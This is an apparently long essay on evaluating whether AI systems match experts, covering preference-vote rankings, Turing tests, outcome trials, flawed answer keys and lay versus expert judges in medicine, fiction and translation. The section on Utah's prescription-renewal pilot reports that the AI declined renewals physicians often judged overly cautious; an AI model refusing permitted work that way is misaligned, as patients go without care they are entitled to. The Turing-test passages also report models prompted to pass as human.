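Preference-voting sites collect large numbers of users' verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known of them, a visitor types a request and receives answers from two unnamed AI systems. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and then learns which systems wrote them. The comparison is blind, and because visitors write their own requests, these reflect what people want to ask rather than what a test designer thought of.

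The site turns the votes into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single rating. If *d* is system A's rating minus system B's, the model assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

and a computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The number 400 only sets the scale. If A is 100 points ahead, voters should prefer its answer 64% of the time. A lead of 20 points, which may be enough to separate neighbours on a leaderboard, means 53%. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if no visitor has ever compared the two. This lets a site rank a large number of systems without testing every pair.

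This convenience depends on the assumption that one scale of quality fits all voters. If half the voters are lawyers who always prefer A and the other half are novelists who always prefer B, the two systems will get equal ratings. The model will then predict a 50% chance that a lawyer prefers A, even though every lawyer does. A person with a particular job to do may therefore learn little from ratings averaged over people with other jobs.

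A more serious problem for a threshold test is that the formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every system's rating would change nothing. The top system is the one voters like best among those in the table, but all of them could be worse than a competent professional. Ratings can show how a system compares with experts only if human experts' answers are in the same pool, as the professors' answers were in Salinas and colleagues' study.

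Voters also respond to presentation. Analysts can estimate this effect by adding terms to *d* for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold type. If twice the length were worth 60 points, the longer of two otherwise equal answers would win 59% of votes. When the operators of Chatbot Arena fitted a model of this kind in 2024, they found that length had a larger effect than the formatting features, and that adjusting for style changed some systems' rankings. The adjustment is not clearly an improvement, because an answer may be longer for a good reason, such as a warning about side effects. Longer answers also did better with the law professors, so the effect is not limited to laypeople.

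### Passing for human and working like an expert

The Turing test is another kind of vote, in which people question either one hidden partner or a human and a machine at once, then say who is human. The evidence suggests that these tests measure something other than whether a machine has earned the trust people would give a human.

In a University of California San Diego study published in May 2026, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a language model, then said which was the human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, they picked it as the human 73% of the time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. That difference is worth about 270 points on the scale used for preference votes, though playing a persona would not have taught the model any medicine or law. Popular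 AI (2026) reports in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) tested how well people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. In their experiment, 111 undergraduates played 616 rounds, some as interrogators and some as the hidden humans, and 50 other participants read transcripts. The interrogators were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking one's own questions therefore helped little, perhaps because interrogators didn't know which questions would reveal a machine. When GPT-4o had instructions to write informally and make spelling mistakes, readers took it for a human 84% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. When it had minimal instructions, they took it for a human 30% of the time. One judge was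 completely confident that GPT-4o was a person because it used texting abbreviations such as "hbu".

The humans in these rounds were students making conversation, so a machine that people mistook for them matched undergraduates at small talk. That is not evidence that it can do expert work such as treating meningitis, which most undergraduates cannot do.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) tested imitation much more broadly in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (first circulated as *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*), with 1,916 human judges and 72,191 trials. Judges saw a response to one of six tasks, such as captioning a photograph or holding a conversation, and said whether a human or a machine had produced it. Zhang and colleagues measure how easy the machines were to detect by averaging the share of human responses and the share of machine responses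 that judges identified correctly, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. For conversations the shares were 66% and 47%, which gives about 0.57.

Their results also show that imitating people is different from being competent. One image-captioning system, GIT, scored higher than another, BLIP, on standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP passed for human more often. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which a half-hidden dog looks like a wolf. A machine that calls it a wolf is wrong, but it has imitated the people who make the same mistake. Competence can also help judges identify a machine. In a live version of the test, they identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that technical questions in chemistry or physics can help, because the machine answers them more easily than an ordinary person would. Judges made some mistakes when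 the machine was instead a Llama model without its safeguards. Most of the systems in this study and in Rathi and colleagues' are old, so the detection rates may not hold for current ones, but resembling a person is different from being right whichever model is tested.

Some writers who think AI has come very far make a similar distinction. ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* describes an article in *Nature* that places adequate conversation and school exams at a "Turing-test level" and olympiad gold medals, doctoral exam problems and complex programming at a separate "expert level". The *Nature* article concludes that language models have reached both. But it is about general intelligence, and a list of successes doesn't show how often a system makes a serious error on a particular task.

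### Expert interrogators and the users' reply

One objection to these tests is that passing means little unless the interrogators are experts, rather than students or crowdworkers. Whether this is right depends on what they are experts in. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine responses better than other judges but were no better at recognising human ones. In Rathi and colleagues' study, people who reported knowing more about language models were no more accurate. Using language models as interrogators does not solve the problem either. GPT-4o was right 49% of the time on the same transcripts, and Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports a Paris experiment in which seven models from about mid-2025 questioned hidden partners. They identified only three of 49 machines that had minimal instructions to act human, and none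 of those with detailed instructions.

Better detection still wouldn't make the test a measure of expert work. An AI specialist may recognise a chatbot from its phrasing without knowing whether its advice on drug doses is safe. A pharmacist can check this by asking about a patient with failing kidneys, which is why Feigenbaum wanted interrogators from the field under test. The objection is correct if the test is meant to establish expert level, provided that the pharmacist judges the answers and not who or what wrote them.

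Defenders of users' judgement can concede all this and still make their second claim, that usefulness is a legitimate standard of its own. Some philosophers build it into the definition of an expert. According to *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, the novice-oriented account defines being an expert as being able to help laypeople cognitively. On that account, a brilliant specialist whom no patient can understand lacks something essential to expertise. *What Do Experts Know* notes that Croce prefers a research-oriented account instead. Goldman's stricter 2001 definition required a substantial body of true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions correctly, so knowing somewhat more than an ill-informed public would not be enough.

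The users' reply is strongest when the realistic alternative is no help. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has good reason to ask whether a chatbot leaves her better off, and it could do so while performing well below a lawyer's level. But even on the novice-oriented account, help counts only if it succeeds. A patient with pancreatic cancer who is grateful for clear advice to avoid fat has not been helped, whatever she would say in a survey. Mistakes can also burden people who did not choose to use the system, such as the judge and the opponent who spent time on Jean Laprade's false citations.

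Users' judgement is therefore easiest to defend on questions they can answer and whose consequences they bear. A hospital could reasonably let patients decide whether a letter about their treatment is clear, and still have a doctor check that the recommended treatment is safe.

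## The view that measured results should decide

A third view is that work should be judged by its results. A patient who finds a letter clear and a doctor who finds its advice safe can both be wrong, so supporters of this view would check what happened to the patient. They treat an opinion about a piece of work as a prediction of its results, and see no reason to keep relying on the prediction once they know the results.

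This argument is strongest against mistakes that a whole profession shares. Neither a larger panel nor blinding removes such a mistake, but an outcome can expose it. Outcomes can also show that a system is better than its judges. If a program diagnoses a disease that every specialist on the panel would have missed, the panel will mark the diagnosis wrong even though a biopsy will confirm it. Professional pride also has less influence on the verdict, since a radiologist's feelings about a program don't affect whether a woman develops cancer.

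### Statistical formulas and clinicians

The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using the same information to make a prediction, such as whether a prisoner on parole would reoffend. In the clinical method, a professional considers the information, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the statistical method, a fixed formula combines the information. The formula did at least as well as the professional in all of the roughly twenty studies Meehl had, or in all but one by a later count, although many of the formulas were far from the best possible. Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* and found that the formula was almost always as good or better.

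These studies compare ways of combining information, which people often still had to gather. In one early study the formula used psychiatric raters' rather vague impressions and still clearly beat the clinicians. The clinicians could hardly have discovered this by reading the formula's predictions before the outcomes were known, because they would probably have compared those predictions with their own and marked the formula down where it correctly disagreed with them.

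In *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972), de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues compared a program's diagnoses with doctors' in a working hospital, in real time and without selecting the patients. The program used Bayes' theorem, starting from how common each disease had been among earlier patients and adjusting the odds for each symptom the doctors recorded. It was right for 91.8% of 304 patients, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right for 79.6%.

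When the trial closed in August 1972, it had covered 552 patients, and the program was still more accurate than the doctors, by 91.5% to 81.2%. The doctors had improved considerably during the trial. The share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons did far fewer unnecessary abdominal operations. After the trial, these figures moved back towards their old levels. *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues, 1975) reports a similar pattern among staff who were new to the system. The accuracy of doctors working without the computer's help rose from 73% to 84% in five months, then fell back when the researchers withdrew the computer's feedback. Before-and-after figures can't rule out other causes, but the two reversals make it likely that feedback caused the improvement. The doctors' original scores may therefore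 reflect how rarely they had learned of their mistakes as much as their ability.

### Experts who never learn the outcome

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Goldfarb and colleagues cite in defence of expert judges, explain why feedback matters so much. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, in the tradition that Meehl began, while Klein had studied firefighters and other practitioners whose quick judgements were often right. They agreed that intuitive expertise requires a regular environment, in which the cues an expert can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next, and long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. A skilled poker player loses many hands, but the odds stay the same from one night to the next and she soon sees the other cards.

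Experts can get little feedback even in a field with regular patterns. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what the illness turned out to be. A radiologist who calls a mammogram normal may not learn about a cancer that another hospital finds eighteen months later, and a lawyer who advises a client to settle never sees the trial that would have followed. Years of such work can make people faster and more confident without making them more accurate. Agreement among them is also weak evidence that they are right, because fifty radiologists who have never learned about their missed cancers may all miss the same one.

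Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to foresee which of his patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease.

Before relying on a panel of experts to judge an AI system, a tester should ask how often the experts find out that they were wrong. If they seldom do, their verdict may show only that the system follows the profession's habits, and someone will have to trace the outcomes instead.

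### A test on the records of 76 emergency patients

Hospital records offer an easy way to do this because they already contain the outcomes. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OpenAI's o1, both now old, with doctors in six experiments. Five used written cases and a preview version of o1. The sixth used the full o1 and the records of 76 randomly chosen patients whom a Boston hospital had admitted through its emergency room.

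Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) describe the method in more detail in an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They gave o1, GPT-4o (another OpenAI model) and two specialists in internal medicine the information that staff had recorded at each of three stages. At each stage, each model and doctor listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors read the whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on the final diagnosis. They then scored each list from 0, for nothing close to that diagnosis, to 5, for a list that contained it exactly. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

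| Stage | Information from the record | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, complaint, vital signs, nurse's note and provisional diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | History, examination, doctor's reasoning, scan reports, laboratory results | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | Admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

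At triage, o1 succeeded for 51 patients and the better physician for 42. By admission the lead shrank to two patients, and the differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. The blinding worked much better than in GDPval because software rewrote every list in the same plain format. When the scorers had to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

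Scoring against the final diagnosis is a firmer test than a preference vote, but it still involved opinion. The two doctors gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before discussing their scores, though many of the disagreements may have been small. They had also chosen the diagnoses they scored against. And a record contains only what the hospital eventually found, so if nobody discovered a patient's real illness, a system that named it would have scored badly.

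A study of records also leaves out most of what an emergency department does. Kristen Panthagani, a doctor completing her training in emergency medicine, points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that the staff had already questioned and examined the patients and ordered the tests. The model only had to interpret the results. If o1 had been in charge and had suspected the wrong disease at triage, it might have ordered different tests, and we can't tell from the records what would have happened. All 76 patients were ill enough to be admitted, so the study includes nobody the emergency team sent home, for whom a missed diagnosis could do great harm.

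Panthagani objects to the scoring as well as to the choice of physicians, neither of whom practised emergency medicine. An emergency doctor who sees a patient with chest pain will list a heart attack ahead of heartburn even when heartburn is more likely, because her first job is to find whatever could kill the patient. Counting correct final diagnoses penalises her for this. Panthagani would count missed deadly diagnoses instead. Brodeur and colleagues did something similar in one of their experiments with written cases and found that the model's advantage over doctors was not statistically significant.

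The score also doesn't measure the harm a long list can cause. Brodeur himself warned that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do more harm than good, according to Fortune (2026). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong, so its errors could be concentrated among elderly people or those who don't speak English. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and want trials that follow patients forward in time.

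### A randomised trial of breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial followed patients after screening and measured mistakes that no panel could have seen at the time. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as in ordinary Swedish screening. In the other, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, then one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

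The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The trial's non-inferiority margin was 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the ratio stayed below 1.2. The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, despite AusDoc's headline.

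AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, but the AI group had only about ten fewer interval cancers. The detection rate counts every additional cancer as a success, but some were probably slow ones that a later round would have caught. Finding those early may help. Others might never have caused problems, in which case treating them did harm.

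Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial is evidence for radiologists working with an AI system, but provides little evidence about the system on its own. Evidence about the combination is probably more useful to a hospital deciding how to run its screening programme.

### Utah's staged pilot of prescription renewals

Utah is trying to gather evidence in stages before it lets a system act alone. Early in 2026 the state began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests for about 190 common drugs. The system may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

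Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes the rule for moving between stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI's decisions take effect and licensed professionals review every one afterwards. In the third stage, reviewers check only a random sample. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also gives the figures of 250 and 1,000.

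Other accounts differ. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, after which reviewers sample 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% for the second stage. These differences matter for safety. If the count starts again for each category, a doctor must still review the system's first 250 antidepressant renewals even if it has done well with blood pressure tablets. A reviewer who sees every decision will also catch many mistakes that a 10% sample would miss. All these accounts describe a rule based on the number of cases, and none mentions a score the system must reach. 250 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. The state can require changes if it sees a risk.

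The first five months of data, which Fierce Healthcare summarises, come from Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In 97%, either the first physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it overly cautious in 31% of those. Across both groups, the first physician agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions. Before the pilot, Doctronic said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The company may have measured that differently, but the gap is a good reason to collect new evidence where people will use a system.

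So far, though, Utah has mostly measured agreement with physicians, which again relies on expert opinion, this time without blinding. About three months into the pilot, the Office of AI Policy had no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later stages. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage. The state's medical licensing board had asked in April for the pilot to be suspended immediately, and the office responded by setting up a joint working group with the board.

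Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Doing so is a reasonable response to excessive caution, but the changed system will make different decisions, so the cases physicians have already reviewed become weaker evidence about it.

### When the answer key is wrong or uncertain

Scoring work against the truth requires a correct answer key. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, contains 500 real software problems, and a system writes a fix for each. The answer key is a set of automatic tests that decide whether the fix works, so scoring doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

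That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a programmer who solved everything correctly could have scored as low as 84%. The unaudited problems may be sounder, since OpenAI chose to audit the ones that were hard for models. The audit also found that the training data of leading models had included some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes, so some of the highest scores may partly reflect memorization. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

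In medicine the answer key is often a majority vote, which creates a more basic problem than faulty entries. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, using a model as simple as a coin toss. Suppose five radiologists examine an X-ray and vote three to two that it shows an enlarged heart, so the key says "enlarged". Another radiologist with the same training has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the key, so that is her expected accuracy on X-rays like this one, however good she is. Someone guessing at random would average 50%. On 100 such X-rays, her chance of scoring 80 or more is about one in 60,000.

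If *p* is the share of experts who favour the majority answer in a group of cases and *n* is the number of cases in that group, then over a whole test

expected expert accuracy = Σ(*n* × *p*) / Σ*n*

An expert outscores a guesser by ten percentage points on a test made up of three-to-two votes, and by up to fifty on one made up of unanimous votes. Including many contested cases therefore makes weak systems look nearly as good as experts.

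Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had already labelled. They compared several AI models with three more radiologists. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3 on whether an X-ray shows a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker:

| Vote among the five radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of the three other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
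| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

The gap is five points where the experts were split and 26 points where they all agreed. The overall result is more misleading for enlarged hearts. The radiologists and Gemini 3 had nearly equal F1 scores overall, 0.68 and 0.66, but on the unanimous X-rays they scored 0.70 and 0.35. Only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one for support devices. Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed about 200,000 mammograms, but they had no independent doctors to compare with the AI. They simulated a doctor by drawing from the same votes that had set the answer key, which guarantees a perfect human score on every unanimous case.

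They recommend collecting several expert answers per case and reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when even experts score poorly. On questions with two possible answers, they would not draw conclusions from an overall score alone if it is below 80%. This is good advice, but a tester who dropped the contested cases altogether would lose the ones where a patient most needs help, including the meningitis case that split MYCIN's judges four to four. An answer key made from votes also measures agreement with the panel, which can be wrong even when it is unanimous. To find out who was right about a contested scan, a tester needs evidence from outside the vote, such as a biopsy or two years of follow-up.

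### Formally checked proofs

Mathematical proofs can be checked without taking a vote or waiting. A person or an AI system writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean. A small component called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. The proof's tone and layout do not affect the result. This check is also far more complete than the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Testing a sorting program on a thousand lists shows that it works on those lists, while a formal proof can show that it sorts every possible list.

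A mathematician still has to read the formal statement to make sure it means what people think it means. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing a number by zero also gives 0. A writer who forgets this can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, which the kernel can check.

A checked proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important. Checking the proofs wouldn't have prevented Kevin Weil's mistake about the Erdős problems, because he was wrong about whether the solutions were new. And most professional work has no theorem to check. Nobody knows how to state in Lean that a contract serves the client's interests, or that a letter to a family doctor recommends the right next step.

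## Can people without expertise recognise expert work?

When work can't be formally checked and its results may take months to appear, somebody has to judge it by reading it. People who ask a chatbot about a rash or a lease usually judge the answer themselves. Their opinions are evidence of expert-level reliability only if laypeople rate good work above bad work before they know how things turned out.

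### Medical answers from doctors and from GPT-3

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. An earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), describes the experiments at length. The researchers took 150 questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where patients write to registered physicians, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and makes far more mistakes than current models.

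Four physicians said whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Shekar and colleagues counted these as 3, 2 and 1 points and called an answer "high accuracy" if it scored at least 10 out of 12. That put 56% of the answers in the high group and 44% in the low group. An answer that drew one yes and three maybes scored 9, so it went into the low group even though no physician had called it wrong.

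They then chose 30 answers of each kind, plus 30 from doctors, and ran three experiments with 100 recruits each. Every participant saw ten answers picked at random. In the first experiment, participants guessed who had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for the doctors' answers, 53% for the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for the low-accuracy ones, all close to chance. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

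In the second experiment, people who didn't know the source rated the answers:

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

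Participants rated the accurate AI answers a little higher than the inaccurate ones, but the difference is too small to be much use. Suppose a layperson asks GPT-3 a hundred questions and keeps only the answers that seem valid to her. At the rates in the table, this would raise the share of answers in the high-accuracy group from 56% to 58%.

Laypeople weren't clearly wrong to rate GPT-3 as highly as the HealthTap doctors. Six other physicians rated the doctors' answers and all 150 AI answers without knowing the source, and their ratings showed no significant difference in accuracy. Nobody had selected the doctors' answers for accuracy, and HealthTap replies can be hurried, with abbreviations and typing errors. The laypeople's mistake was to rate GPT-3's weak answers almost as highly as its good ones.

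One exchange shows why it is hard for people without expertise to recognise expert work. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Someone who doesn't know what causes the condition could easily think GPT-3's answer was the more careful one.

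In the third experiment, each participant was told that all the answers they read came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the true source. These labels made little difference to most ratings. Participants found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy with the doctor label than with either of the others, but the doctor label did not detectably increase trust in low-accuracy ones. Shekar and colleagues conclude that a trusted source and a good answer reinforce each other. I would not put much weight on this, because they asked eight questions about each of three kinds of answer, and about one of those 24 comparisons would be significant by chance alone.

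 Physicians reacted to labels far more strongly, and marked AI answers down when they knew the source.

### Fiction judged by trained writers and by other readers

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared lay and expert judges. They recruited 28 trained writers, nearly all from American creative-writing programmes, who wrote 150 passages in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The writers received $75 for each passage of 200 to 450 words and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, wrote passages from the same instructions and samples. The writers and 131 college-educated laypeople then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Three writers and five laypeople judged each pair, and the majority in each group decided that group's verdict. No writer judged their own work.

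The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, choosing them in 82.7% of pairs, while the laypeople chose them in 44.0% and had no firm preference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing, but that overstates this part of their data, because coin tosses would often split 150 pairs as unevenly as 44% to 56%. Laypeople were also almost evenly split when asked which passage came closer to the original author's style, choosing the human one 52.7% of the time.

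Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors. After this, the writers preferred the AI's passage in 62% of 90 pairs and the laypeople in 69%. Support for the human passages fell by 45 percentage points among the writers and by 13 among the laypeople. Fine-tuning probably removed the clichés and overwrought phrases that the writers had been marking down. If so, the laypeople reacted less because those faults had not bothered them much.

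The lay judges also disagreed with one another. Chakrabarty and Dhillon measure agreement with kappa, which compares how often judges agree, *P*(A), with how often they would agree by chance, *P*(E):

κ = (*P*(A) − *P*(E)) / (1 − *P*(E))

The writers' agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.41 to 0.67, while the lay judges' ranged from 0.07 to 0.22. If chance agreement is 50%, two writers would agree on roughly 70% to 84% of pairs and two laypeople on 54% to 61%. A lay majority on one pair of passages is therefore a weak predictor of what the next five laypeople would choose.

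The two groups gave different reasons. Laypeople praised writing that flowed well, was organised or was easy to follow, and called passages moving or beautiful without saying why. The writers gave longer explanations and pointed to particular lines, what the narrator could know, and whether an image served the theme. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. But even the writers sometimes preferred the text that was easier to read. When one of them learned that she had preferred an AI's passage, she said she had been looking "primarily for just readability".

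A reader who likes clear prose isn't making a mistake in the way that a patient who trusts a wrong dose is. The writers had also trained in similar programmes and were judging one another's work, so their verdicts partly reflect a shared taste. Still, lay votes were a poor guide to whether a passage met the standard of trained writers. Lay readers split almost evenly on passages that the writers rejected four times in five.

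### The dispute over human parity in translation

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. This definition is too easy to satisfy, because a tester who collects very few scores will rarely find a significant difference. A non-inferiority test would have avoided this problem by requiring evidence that the machine's scores were no more than a set margin below the human scores.

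The critics concentrated on the judges and on what they saw. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences in random order. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, took the same translations and hired professional translators with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Four of them compared the translations with the Chinese source and judged which conveyed the meaning better. Four others saw only the English and judged which read better. Ties were possible, and these are the shares of the remaining judgements that favoured the human translation:

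| | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conveys the meaning better | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Is better English | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

Professional translators could not tell human from machine translations when they judged the meaning one sentence at a time. They could when they read whole articles, although the result is modest, and it is less certain than the number of judgements suggests because the four translators were judging the same fifty articles. In six sentences from an article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" every time, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A judge who sees only one of those sentences cannot notice that the name changes.

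*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reports another flaw: about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. The human translations were significantly better than Microsoft's on text originally written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on text originally written in English.

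Toral and colleagues compared two professional translators with three bilingual researchers who had no translation qualifications. All five judged the sentences in order and could see the neighbouring ones. In ratings computed from the professionals' rankings, the human translations scored 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's machine translations. The non-experts' rankings gave a gap of 0.38, which was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13 for the non-experts. With so few judges, the effect of expertise is hard to separate from other differences between them. All three non-experts were native Chinese speakers, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker and may have noticed more faults in the English.

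Later work supported the critics. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag and colleagues, 2021), professional translators marked the errors in full documents. They ranked the systems quite differently from crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations. Toral's *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) rejected most of the claims made at a 2019 competition but let one stand, that of human parity from English into German. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) advises testers to use professional translators, whole documents and texts in their original language.

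Crowds used to be better judges. Läubli and colleagues cite research on systems from 2012 which concluded that crowd workers could evaluate machine translation on their own, given proper quality control. Those systems made errors that any bilingual reader could see. As translations became more fluent, the remaining errors were harder to spot and the crowd's verdicts became less useful. This is a problem for anyone who wants laypeople to run a threshold test, because they are least useful when a system is close to expert level.

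The 2018 results are too old to show how good machine translation is now. The systems of that time translated each sentence separately, whereas current language models can read a whole document first, so they are less likely to give one app three names. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of research on how well people detect AI work, describes a 2025 study in which university instructors correctly identified machine translations from English into Arabic only 28% of the time. Only twenty instructors took part, and they may have called most translations human. Still, their answers suggest that machine translation is no longer obvious to people who teach languages. Whether it matches professional work in 2026 depends on the language, the type of text and how serious an error would be, and a low detection rate isn't enough to establish that in any of these cases.

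### Fluency, omissions and visible mistakes

Laypeople in these experiments seem to have judged quality by ease of reading. Shekar and colleagues' participants said they understood the AI's answers, including the inaccurate ones, better than the doctors'. The answers did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula, but such formulas count syllables and words per sentence, so they miss typing errors, unexplained abbreviations and sentences that stop halfway. A confident tone probably has a similar effect, since at least one of Bean and colleagues' participants relied on it.

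Judging expertise by fluency is sensible when fluency is hard to fake. A person who writes clearly about kidney disease has usually studied it, because learning the vocabulary takes years. A language model can write equally clear prose about a treatment that works and one that doesn't, so its fluency is much weaker evidence that its answers are correct.

The same pattern may hold for more recent models. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave several systems a package of research procedures and asked reviewers to rate the resulting plans for a cancer study. Non-specialists rated Kimi K2.6's plans 1.68 points higher on a seven-point scale when it used the package, while the experts' average rating did not change. The package may have made the plans look better organised without making them sounder. But the comparison used only one plan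 without the package and two with it, the two experts did not agree with each other, and the company that ran the test supplies the package.

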